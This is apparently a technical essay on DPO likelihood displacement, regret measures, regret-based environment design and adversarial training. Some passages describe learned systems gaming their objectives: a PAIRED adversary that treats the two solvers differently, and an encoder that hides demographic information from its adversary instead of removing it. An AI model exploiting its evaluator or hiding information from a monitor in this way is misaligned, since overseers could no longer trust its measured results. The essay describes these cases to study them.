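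Sometimes the designer should want both answers to fall. A preference pair shows which answer is better, but not whether either is good. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) reports that about 80% of the preferred answers in UltraFeedback came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If the model in training already writes answers worth 9 out of 10, making an answer worth 8 more likely would make it worse. The method therefore has two versions. With r⁺ and r⁻ for β times each answer's gain in log probability, *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) gives their losses as:

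- APO-zero: −σ(r⁺) + σ(r⁻), which raises the preferred answer and lowers the rejected one
- APO-down: σ(r⁺) − σ(r⁺ − r⁻), which lowers both, but the rejected one more

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that in models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, a more likely preferred answer did not reliably mean better performance. Higher likelihood went with better recall of facts, while slightly lower likelihood went with more varied answers and better results on new prompts. They suggest two signs that the likelihood has fallen too far: the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens become more uneven, and their combined probability shrinks.

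### Damage from repeated training

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the KL penalty behind DPO. Let t be an answer's new probability divided by its reference probability. The KL divergence is the sum of π_ref · t log t over all answers. The sum is never negative, but a single term can be, and each term is lowest when t = 1/e, where the answer has about 37% of its reference probability.

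Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that counts only the answers in the training data. In that objective, lowering both answers to 37% of their reference probability earns a bonus that no other term offsets. If some answer outside the data has a reward at least as high as a training answer's, the objective's best policies never give that training answer more than 37% of its reference probability. This condition is easy to meet when the data contain only two answers per prompt. The proof concerns the best policies, so it does not show how close training will get to them.

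They replaced t log t with ½(log t)², which is lowest at t = 1, and called the result SquaredPO. It pulls harder on an answer the further that answer falls. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with the original model's:

| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
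| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Of the preferred answers that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% kept getting less likely in every later pass under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. SquaredPO prevented the damage from repeated training, but the model's win rate of 51% means it had barely improved on the original. After a single pass, DPO was at least as good as SquaredPO.

### What it costs to protect the preferred answer

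Pal and colleagues proposed a more direct repair, DPO-Positive, in *Smaug* (2024). As Shi and colleagues describe it, the method adds a term to the margin to keep the preferred answer at least as likely as it was under the reference model. The margin becomes

M − λ · max(0, log π_ref(y⁺) − log π(y⁺))

In the example where both answers fall, with λ = 5, the adjusted margin is 8 − 5 × 2 = −2, which is worse than the starting value of 0. If the preferred answer stays at −10 and the rejected one falls to −18, the adjusted margin is 8 because no penalty applies. Because the penalty is inside the margin, a large enough fall in the rejected answer can still offset it. If the rejected answer in the first example fell to −30 instead of −20, the adjusted margin would be 18 − 10 = 8.

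A more common choice is to add −λ log π(y⁺) to the loss, which rewards the model for making the preferred answer more likely even if that answer's probability hasn't fallen. Shi and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 and NVIDIA's Nemotron used such a term. Results depend on the weight λ. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried five values from 0.01 to 0.5 and got the best results with 0.03.

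Im and colleagues try to preserve the pair's total probability instead. In its simplest form, their penalty is

λ · [log((π(y⁺) + π(y⁻))/(π_ref(y⁺) + π_ref(y⁻)))]²

If the rejected answer becomes almost impossible, the preferred answer's probability must nearly double to keep their total the same, so little probability moves to answers outside the pair. The tested version, N-DPO, uses each answer's average probability per token. The table shows how often a judge model preferred each model's answers to GPT-4's, adjusted for length. Brackets show the average change in points on seven general tests.

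| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7% (−2.8) | 21.7% (−3.3) | 9.0% (−1.6) |
| DPO with likelihood term | 20.1% (+3.9) | 4.1% (+0.5) | 2.7% (−4.9) |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2% (+0.8) | 15.9% (+1.4) | 4.4% (+1.3) |
| N-DPO | 25.5% (−1.0) | 25.0% (+3.0) | 9.9% (+0.7) |

DPO-Positive protected the models' general abilities, but their answers won no more often than before training. If many preferred answers in UltraFeedback are mediocre, forcing a model to keep them likely may stop it from shifting probability to better ones. N-DPO did better than DPO on both measures for all three models, perhaps because it limits how much probability leaves the pair without tying the preferred answer's probability to a fixed level.

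### Current training recipes

Developers can also choose pairs with a larger difference in quality. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes taking answers that the model no longer gained from copying and pairing them with much worse ones. This recipe builds on *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which found that a model can improve even when the preferred answers are weak, as long as the rejected ones are weaker. The two answers in such a pair may also be less similar in the way that causes displacement, but a difference in quality does not guarantee a low CHES score.

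*Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report from November, divides each answer's gain in log probability by its number of tokens and sets β to 5. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the same setting for an earlier Olmo model. Dividing by length stops the margin from favouring answers because of their length, but the preferred answer can still become less likely. If both answers in the example have 20 tokens, the margin is −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4, so it still grows even though both answers become less likely.

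Reinforcement learning with GRPO can have a similar effect because it also lowers the probability of answers that score below their group's average. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that correct answers often became less likely or only slightly more likely. According to *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), the effect is stronger when wrong answers resemble right ones. GRPO draws new answers during training, so it can penalize a bad answer that has gained probability, whereas DPO on a fixed set of pairs can't penalize an answer that isn't in its data.

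Developers therefore need to check what the model writes as well as the margin. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes attempts to use DPO to teach a small Brazilian Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests. In one attempt, the training measurements were nearly perfect, but when the model wrote its own answers to 16 new harmful requests, it refused none of them.

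## Does low regret show that an agent chose well?

Low regret means that an agent obtained nearly the best available return. It shows that the agent chose well only if the agent's own behaviour did not reduce that best return. Under the most common definition, an agent can lower the best available return and have zero regret after earning about a third of what it could have earned by acting differently.

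### Regret on the events that occurred

External regret compares the agent with the best single action it could have repeated throughout, given the events that actually occurred:

external regret = max_a Σ u(a, b_t) − Σ u(a_t, b_t)

Here a_t is the agent's action in round t, b_t is the event in that round, u is the payoff, and a is one action repeated in every round.

Suppose a shopkeeper stocks either umbrellas or sunglasses each day, earning $10 if the stock suits the weather and nothing if it doesn't. Over 100 days, 60 of them wet, the shopkeeper earns $550. Stocking umbrellas every day would have earned $600, so the external regret is $50. The weather doesn't depend on the stock, so the shopkeeper really could have earned $600.

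The regret formula changes the agent's action but keeps the events the same. This is harmless when the events are weather, but misleading when they are the moves of someone who reacts to the agent.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player 0. Suppose an agent plays 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

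An agent that always defects against tit-for-tat earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, a total of 104. Tit-for-tat cooperates once and defects 99 times. Against exactly those moves, constant cooperation would have earned 3, so defection was the best fixed action and external regret is zero. But if the agent had cooperated throughout, tit-for-tat would have too, and the agent would have earned 300.

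| Agent's play | Return | Best fixed action against the moves that occurred | External regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 104 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 500 | 200 |
| Cooperate, then defect in the last round | 302 | 500 | 198 |

Constant defection earns the agent 196 less than constant cooperation, but it lowers the comparator by 396. External regret therefore ranks the worst of these three results first.

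Each time a learner cooperates with tit-for-tat, it would have scored 2 more by defecting if tit-for-tat cooperated in that round, and 1 more if tit-for-tat defected. A learner with low external regret must therefore almost never cooperate, so it will score little more than 1 per round.

According to Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, if both players keep their external regret low in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, their average play converges to mutual defection. In the paper's version of the game, each player then earns 0.2 per round. Two players using tit-for-tat would earn 0.6 each, even though their external regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

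### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari pointed out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) that an algorithm can achieve low regret either by reducing its own losses or by increasing the losses of the alternatives. In the second case, they write, it is only "learning how to make its competitors look bad". Suppose an opponent responds to some action by giving every choice the same high loss in the next round. An algorithm that keeps repeating that action loses heavily, but so do all its alternatives, and its regret therefore stops growing.

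They proposed policy regret instead, which asks what would have happened if the agent had repeated another action and the opponent had reacted to that:

policy regret = max_a U(a, a, …, a) − U(a₁, a₂, …, a_T)

U is the total return, including the effect of the opponent's reactions. Against tit-for-tat, the best repeated action is cooperation, so constant cooperation has a policy regret of 0 and constant defection has a policy regret of 300 − 104 = 196. Cooperating until the last round and then defecting has a policy regret of −2, because it earns more than any repeated action.

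This comparator depends on the opponent's rule for reacting and not on what the agent did, so the agent can lower its policy regret only by earning more. But policy regret is harder to measure than external regret, which anyone who knows the payoffs can calculate from a record of the moves. Calculating policy regret also requires knowing how the opponent would have reacted to moves the agent never made.

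*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low external regret. In the tit-for-tat example it does not, since constant cooperation has a policy regret of zero and an external regret of 200.

### Learning in blocks

Arora and colleagues showed how to keep policy regret low against an opponent whose reactions depend only on the agent's last m actions. In their method, an ordinary learning algorithm picks an action, repeats it for τ rounds, and then learns from the average result as if it came from a single round. If τ is much larger than m, most of the average comes from rounds in which the opponent is reacting only to that action.

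Tit-for-tat remembers one move. The agent's payoffs for a single round and for a block of ten are:

| Agent's previous move or block | Cooperate once | Defect once | Cooperate for ten rounds | Defect for ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 3 | 5 | 30 | 14 |
| Defection | 0 | 1 | 27 | 10 |

Defection always scores higher than cooperation in a single round but lower over a block of ten, so an algorithm that minimizes ordinary external regret over the blocks will learn to cooperate. Blocks of three rounds would be long enough for this.

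The cost is slower learning. If R(J) is a limit on the algorithm's external regret over J rounds, and each round's loss lies between 0 and 1, the policy regret over T rounds is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

For a choice among a fixed number of actions, R(J) can grow as the square root of J, and policy regret then grows as T^(2/3) with the best block length. With a million rounds, a memory of one round, R(J) equal to √J, and blocks of 100 rounds, the limit on policy regret is 10,000 + 10,000 + 100 = 20,100, or about 0.02 per round. Without blocks, the same algorithm's limit on external regret would be 1,000.

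*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses the same kind of opponent in games where players see only part of the situation. The opponent's response stops changing once the learner has kept the same policy for m episodes in a row.

Liu and colleagues object that a limited memory is too strict a condition for repeated games. An early move can affect what the other players see, and so what they do, long after everyone has forgotten it. For example, if two players both use tit-for-tat and one defects by accident, they take turns defecting forever, although each remembers only one move. Liu and colleagues also want a stronger comparator than one repeated action. Their measure, repeated policy regret, holds the other players' strategies fixed rather than their moves. It compares the agent with the best strategy it could have used, including strategies that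 react to the other players. By this measure, two tit-for-tat players have low regret.

Low regret is harder to achieve under this stronger comparison. Liu and colleagues prove that no agent can guarantee low repeated policy regret without limits on how much the comparison strategy changes over time and on how much both it and the opponents react to distant events. Finding the best strategy is also a harder optimization problem, and they give three algorithms for it. In experiments on games such as the stag hunt, where two players do best by cooperating but each can choose a safe option alone, minimizing the paper's regret measures led to more cooperation and higher payoffs.

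### Mistakes that cannot be undone

No algorithm can guarantee that its average policy regret approaches zero if there is no limit on the opponent's memory. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent that reacts only to the first move. Any algorithm has some probability p of starting with a given action y. If it does, it loses 1 in every later round whatever it chooses, and otherwise it loses nothing in those rounds. If p is one half and there are 1,000 rounds, the algorithm's expected loss is about 500. It would have lost nothing by repeating any other action, so its policy regret is also about 500. Its external regret is zero, because all actions have the same loss in each round.

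*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls a similar case "Heaven or Hell". An agent chooses between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Suppose the good place gives a reward of 10 a day and the bad place gives 1. An agent that enters the bad place gets 100 over 100 days, which is 900 less than it could have had. But some researchers measure regret by comparing the agent with a better policy only in the states the agent reaches. By that measure, the agent has no further regret from the second day on, because every action in the bad place gives 1. A side-effect penalty that uses the default action in the current state as its baseline is misleading in the same way.

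Plaut and colleagues argue that this comparison is unsuitable for errors such as car crashes, which good driving afterwards cannot make up for. They instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and then follows a separate path. If the mentor would have entered the good place, the agent's regret over the 100 days is 900, and nothing it does in the bad place can reduce the mentor's total.

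Even with a better measure, an agent with no prior knowledge cannot tell which of the two actions is safe, and trying one to find out may be the mistake. Plaut and colleagues therefore let the agent ask the mentor what to do in situations unlike any it has met before. They prove that the agent's average regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero.

The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one state also applies to similar states. Even then, learning can be extremely slow if describing a state takes many features. The bound on regret grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features. With ten features, halving the average regret per step could take about four million times as many steps. Low regret also shows only that the agent did about as well as the mentor, who may not have chosen well.

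### Regret as a guide to training environments

High regret can be useful during training because it identifies environments where an agent could do better. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), Dennis, Jaques and colleagues used it to generate environments automatically. A developer supplies an environment with some features left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and a program fills them in. Each finished version is called a level.

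Random levels rarely contain anything as structured as a maze. Another approach trains a level designer to make the agent's return as low as possible, but the designer can then simply wall in the goal. Dennis and colleagues added a second solver to show what was possible. Their method, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), trains three learners:

| Learner | Reward | Whose return it would gain by lowering | Can it do so? |
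|---|---|---|---|
| Protagonist, the agent that the developer wants to train | Protagonist's return − antagonist's return | Antagonist's | No |
| Antagonist, the second solver | Antagonist's return − protagonist's return | Protagonist's | No |
| Adversary, the level designer | Antagonist's return − protagonist's return | Protagonist's | Yes, by building levels that the protagonist fails |

The two solvers attempt the same level in separate copies. If they shared one maze, the protagonist might block a corridor, lowering its own return from 0.5 to 0.4 and the antagonist's from 0.8 to 0.2. Its reward, which is its own return minus the antagonist's, would rise from −0.3 to 0.2. In separate copies, a blocked corridor affects only the solver that blocked it, so on any given level each solver can raise its reward only by raising its own return. The protagonist's results do influence which levels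 the adversary builds later, but each learning step credits the protagonist only for the current level.

The adversary can lower the protagonist's return, and the developer wants it to, within limits. Some invented returns show how the antagonist sets those limits:

| Level | Antagonist | Protagonist | Reward for making the protagonist fail | PAIRED reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
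| Short maze | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Long maze | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary rewarded only when the protagonist fails does at least as well by walling in the goal as by building a hard maze. In PAIRED, an impossible level earns the adversary nothing because the antagonist fails too. If agents earn more for faster solutions, the adversary does best by building the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist can solve short mazes, the adversary has to build longer ones.

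Dennis and colleagues prove that if no learner can gain by changing its own policy, and the adversary and antagonist could not gain by changing theirs together, the protagonist follows a minimax-regret policy, meaning that its regret on its worst level is as low as possible. They acknowledge that training may never reach that point. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) adds that the proof relies on the minimax theorem, which does not apply to the neural networks trained with PAIRED. The paper proposes a modified objective with a proof of convergence, though only to a point where neither side can gain by a small change.

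In the 2020 experiments, agents faced mazes that they had never seen, with 50 attempts at each by agents from five training runs:

| Training levels | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 0% |
| Built to make the agent fail | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

Dennis and colleagues also trained a simulated hopping robot while an adversary applied forces to its joints, and gradually raised the limit on these forces. Once the limit reached its maximum, an adversary trained only to make the robot fail drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while the PAIRED adversary kept the task solvable.

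The same difference appears when the adversary controls a partner in a cooperative game. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), an adversary rewarded only for poor results chose partners that did badly, including one that stood still in a corner. An agent trained with partners chosen by regret performed better. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) adds to a PAIRED-style objective the requirement that the adversary's policy be a best response to some way the others might play, which rules out most partners that only obstruct.

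### When the adversary can tell the solvers apart

Separate copies stop the solvers from harming each other, but the adversary can still treat them differently. In the maze experiments it couldn't, because it finished each maze before either solver entered. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, describes an attempt to use PAIRED on a robot task where the adversary changed the resistance of a joint during each run. Training failed, and the adversary appeared to apply noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist while making the task easier for the antagonist.

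Giving the antagonist an easier joint than the protagonist raises the measured regret without finding a task that the protagonist could learn to do better. If the antagonist earns 0.9 with a loose joint and the protagonist earns 0.1 with a stiff one, the measured regret is 0.8. But a perfect solver might also earn only 0.1 with the stiff joint, in which case the protagonist's actual regret would be zero.

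The researchers did not establish how the adversary told the solvers apart. The solvers may have begun to visit different states, so that the current state was enough to identify them. The antagonist could also have learned to return to states that the adversary would recognize, since both gain from a larger difference. A developer can prevent this by making the adversary choose all the forces before either run begins and applying the same sequence to both runs.

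### Estimating the best available return

The antagonist is only a substitute for a perfect solver. It learns from the same levels as the protagonist, so both may fail on a level that a better solver could solve. The measured regret is then zero. Dennis and colleagues partly compensate by letting both solvers try each level several times and comparing the antagonist's best result with the protagonist's average.

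*Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) describes two further difficulties with training. The adversary's task changes as both solvers change, and the adversary has to build a whole level before it receives any reward. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) avoids both difficulties by generating levels at random and returning to those with the highest estimated regret.

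PLR has no antagonist, so it must estimate the best available return in some other way. One common estimate, MaxMC, takes the highest return the agent has obtained on a level and subtracts the return its value network predicts. This makes the comparator depend on the agent's past results. Suppose that solving a level gives a return of 1 and failing gives 0. If the agent has always failed a solvable level and predicts another failure, the estimate is 0 − 0 = 0, although its regret is 1. If it always solves another level but predicts a return of only 0.6, the estimate is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, although its regret is 0.

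Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested how well such estimates work on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task, chosen so that the agent's success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1. MaxMC rose slightly with the agent's success rate and showed no correlation with how much the agent could still learn. Another common estimate did only a little better. The agent therefore spent much of its training on levels it had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the cause is inaccurate value predictions, because values are hard to predict when the robot sees only part of its surroundings.

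They proposed scoring each level by its learnability instead:

learnability = p(1 − p)

where p is the agent's success rate on the level. The score is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds nine times in ten, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Their method typically tries the agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. Half of the training levels then come from this set, and the other half are new random ones.

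To test the trained agents, Rutherford and colleagues sampled 10,000 solvable levels and looked at the levels where each agent did worst. In the navigation task with one robot, the methods had similar average success, but learnability gave better results on these worst levels. It also beat the regret estimates in the three other settings they tried.

Regret itself worked well for choosing levels when it could be calculated. When training used only solvable levels, the agent's failure rate, 1 − p, was close to its true regret, and choosing levels by that score did about as well as choosing them by learnability. When training included impossible levels, the same score performed badly, because the agent always fails those levels and they therefore get the highest score, 1. Learnability scores these levels zero, but it applies only to tasks that an agent either passes or fails.

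In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report a regret estimate that identifies difficult levels better than existing estimates. Combined with a level designer that receives more frequent rewards, it outperformed existing methods, especially in large environments.

### Regret that no agent can reduce

Even an exact measure of regret can misdirect training. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a T-shaped maze with a goal at one end of the crossbar, where the agent can't see which end has the goal. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for going to the other end, so guessing earns 0 on average. A policy that knew where the goal was would earn 1, so a guessing agent has a regret of 1 that it can never reduce.

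Suppose the level designer can also build ordinary mazes that give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal. Regret in these mazes is at most 0.9, even for an agent that never finds the goal. A designer that always picks the level with the highest regret will therefore keep building T-mazes, and the agent will never learn to solve ordinary ones. The agent's worst-case regret is already as low as possible, so training has succeeded by the minimax-regret standard.

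Beukman and colleagues tested this with a game of 64 levers, one of which was correct. On some levels the agent could see the answer, and the payoff was 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. On the rest the answer was hidden, and the payoffs were ten times as large. An agent that guesses on a hidden-answer level earns −9.7 on average out of a possible 10, so its regret is 19.7. Its regret on a visible-answer level is never more than 2. Choosing levels for high regret therefore made the agent train almost entirely on hidden-answer levels. After this training, it mostly failed to use the answer even when it could see it.

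Their solution, ReMiDi, trains in stages. It starts with the highest-regret levels, then sets aside every level the agent can't distinguish from those and trains on what remains. Later stages change the agent's behaviour only in situations that do not arise in the earlier levels, so the agent keeps what it has learned. In the lever game, an agent trained this way chose correctly whenever it could see the answer.

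They also trained simulated robots to walk, mixing the walking levels with levels that required an action the robot had no way of knowing. The average returns for ordinary walking were:

| Training | Ant | Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels with the highest regret | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to contain regret that no agent could reduce. They say that levels with such regret have not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy could often do well on every level and partly because the usual estimates of regret were too inaccurate to identify these levels. Better estimates could make the problem more common. ReMiDi also requires information about which situations can occur in which levels, which may be impractical to obtain outside small simulations.

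Learnability does not necessarily avoid the problem. An agent that guesses at random solves each T-maze half the time, which gives the maze the highest possible learnability score even though the agent has nothing left to learn there.

### Choosing tasks for language models

Developers now use similar scores to choose questions for language models. If a model gets every answer to a question right, or every answer wrong, all the answers earn the same reward. Subtracting the group's average then leaves each answer with a score of zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains models on questions they answer correctly only some of the time. It reports higher final accuracy with several models and sets of reasoning questions, and as few as a third of the usual number of training steps. But a yes-or-no question that the model can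 only guess at would score as highly as a T-maze.

*Frontier Learning* (2026) applies a regret-based score to puzzles, mathematics and graph problems generated by a program with adjustable settings. It calculates the score from answers the model already produced for training, so it needs no second solver. It then keeps the most useful settings and varies them to find others. The method did better than fixed or random sets of problems on five tasks with three model families. On the DICE task, it kept improving after the alternatives had stopped and scored 71.8, against 33.3.

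Other recent work uses learnability. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts it because computing exact regret would require the best policy for every level. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) trains language models to write tasks that another model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Running the solver repeatedly takes a lot of compute, especially on software engineering tasks, so the paper looks for signals of a task's usefulness that take less. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, treats regret and learnability as two ways to find environments that are neither too easy nor too hard. The T-maze shows that neither is guaranteed to find them.

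Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, choose among whole sources of training data. At each step, their program picks the source with the highest recent loss, with a bonus for sources it has not checked lately. In their experiments, the worst source changed about 41 times per 1,000 steps in supervised fine-tuning, 31 times in DPO and 20 times in GRPO. They measure regret as

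Σ (worst source's loss at step t) − T × (lowest possible worst-source loss)

The subtracted part is what the best fixed model would achieve, so the model being trained can't change it. Zang and colleagues prove that average regret approaches zero, but their proof assumes a simpler loss function than a language model has. Because the program uses the loss rather than how far it could fall, a source with many wrong or unpredictable answers could take up much of the training.

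### Training language models to minimize regret

Researchers also use regret to judge language models' decisions and to train the models. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) measured regret in repeated decisions and games, and found simple cases in which GPT-4, then a leading model, failed to keep it low. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) describes later work that trains models to minimize regret directly, which helped them adapt in environments with a single agent. The paper adds a version for swap regret, which measures how much better the agent would have done by replacing one of its actions with another every time it used the first.

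If the events in the training data are fixed in advance, a model can lower its regret only by making better choices. The definition of regret matters much more in a game against an opponent that reacts. Swap regret, like external regret, keeps the opponent's moves fixed, so constant defection against tit-for-tat has a swap regret of zero. A model that minimized either kind of regret in that game would learn to defect and earn 104, while one that minimized policy regret would learn to earn at least 300.

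## What happens when the subtracted term is another learner's success?

Tit-for-tat never changes its rule, but in adversarial training the opponent also learns. The developer scores one learner on the other's failure. That learner's score rises when it improves, but also when its opponent is weak, out of date or facing an impossible task.

### Generators and discriminators

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs) in 2014. A generator network produces images, and a discriminator network gives each image it sees a probability D(x) of being real. The discriminator tries to maximize

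V = E_real[log D(x)] + E_generated[log(1 − D(x))]

and the generator's score is −V. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator sets D(x) to p_real(x)/(p_real(x) + p_gen(x)), where the two p's are the frequencies of the image among real and generated images. If the generator matches the real images perfectly, D(x) is one half everywhere.

Suppose half of the real photographs show cats and half show dogs. The generator's pictures look flawless, but it draws too many cats.

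| Generator's pictures | Discriminator | Generator's score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% cats, 10% dogs | Best possible for these pictures | 1.18 |
| 50% cats, 50% dogs | Best possible for these pictures | 1.39 |
| 90% cats, 10% dogs | Gives every picture a probability of one half | 1.39 |
| All dogs | Still the one from the first row | 2.40 |
| All dogs | Retrained on these pictures | 0.95 |

The generator's score rises to 1.39 if it corrects the mix, but also if the discriminator merely guesses. Because the old discriminator has learned that dogs are usually real, the generator scores highest by drawing only dogs, even though this takes it further from the real mix than where it started.

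In ordinary GAN training, each generator update treats the discriminator as fixed, so the generator is rewarded for exploiting the discriminator's current mistakes but not for making it learn badly. The generator can still switch from producing cats to dogs and back as the discriminator adapts. To check whether the pictures have improved, a developer can train a new discriminator on them from scratch.

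### Removing information from a representation

Developers have used the same kind of contest to make a network discard information. Suppose a company wants a program to judge job applications without regard to the applicant's sex. An encoder network turns each text into a list of numbers, a classifier uses the list for the main task, and an adversary tries to predict the applicant's sex from the same list. The adversary minimizes its own error, while the encoder and the classifier minimize

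main-task error − λ · adversary's error

The company wants the adversary to fail because the information is gone. But the encoder also scores well if the information remains in a form this adversary cannot read. Suppose one number in the list is +1 for women and −1 for men. Once the adversary learns this, the encoder can swap the signs, and the adversary will be wrong every time until it learns the new code. If the signs keep swapping, the adversary may average 50% accuracy, even though the number always encodes the applicant's sex.

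Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether a good result against the training adversary could be trusted. They trained encoders on Twitter messages for tasks such as predicting whether a message was positive or negative. The attribute to be hidden was the writer's age, gender or race, and random guessing would get it right half the time. A program had inferred the race labels from wording and location. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, to recover the attribute.

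In the experiment on sentiment and race, the training adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, which suggested that the information was gone. The fresh classifier reached 56.0% on the same data and 59.7% on messages not used in the adversarial training. The training adversary's accuracy was close to 50% in the other experiments too.

| Main task and hidden attribute | Fresh classifier, no adversarial training | Fresh classifier, after adversarial training | Main-task accuracy, before and after |
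|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% → 64.7% |
| Mentions of other users, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Mentions of other users, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Mentions of other users, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% → 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information in every case, but very little for gender and age. Elazar and Goldberg found that newly trained classifiers could recover the attribute from the encoder's training messages too, so the encoder had not merely memorized how to hide it there. They suspected that the attribute remained recoverable partly because of rare words, since a word that strongly marks one group may appear too seldom for training to remove its effect.

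Stronger adversaries helped only in some cases. Using five adversaries at once cut the fresh classifier's accuracy on sentiment and race to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn the main task. A large enough λ also prevented the encoder from learning it. A bigger adversary reduced the leak for gender but increased it on a version of the sentiment data where race and sentiment were correlated. Periodically restarting the adversary from random weights did no better than these methods.

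Elazar and Goldberg therefore advise developers to ignore the training adversary's score and test the finished encoder with a separately trained classifier, preferably on new data. An accuracy well below 50% is also a warning, because anyone can reverse the classifier's answers. The test can prove a leak but can't rule one out, since a better classifier might find what this one missed.

### One agent sets tasks for another

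A learner can also earn its reward by finding tasks that another learner fails. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, trained two versions of one agent, called Alice and Bob. Alice moves around a simulated world, changes things in it and stops. Bob must then undo what Alice did or, if the world resets, repeat it. Their rewards are

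Bob: −γt_B

Alice: γ · max(0, t_B − t_A)

where t_A and t_B are the numbers of steps they take and γ only sets the scale. If Bob fails, t_B is all the time that Alice left.

Suppose that an episode lasts 30 steps and γ is 1. If Alice takes 5 steps and Bob fails, t_B is 25 and Alice earns 20. If Alice takes 10 steps and Bob fails, t_B is 20 and Alice earns only 10. A task that Bob completes as quickly as Alice did earns Alice nothing. Alice therefore does best with the shortest task that Bob can't yet do. If the world resets, Alice cannot set an impossible task, because Alice has just done it. (PAIRED has a second solver for the same purpose.)

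Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that in a small world without randomness, if neither agent can gain by changing its policy, Bob can get from any state to any other as fast as possible. If Bob were slow at some task, Alice could earn more reward by setting it, and Bob could then earn more by getting faster. In a corridor with 25 positions, an Alice that moved at random helped Bob at first but later held Bob back because it never set long journeys, while a trained Alice kept setting harder tasks.

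### Rewards for writing hard questions

In language-model versions of this game, a setter writes questions and a solver answers them. Often a single model plays both parts with different prompts.

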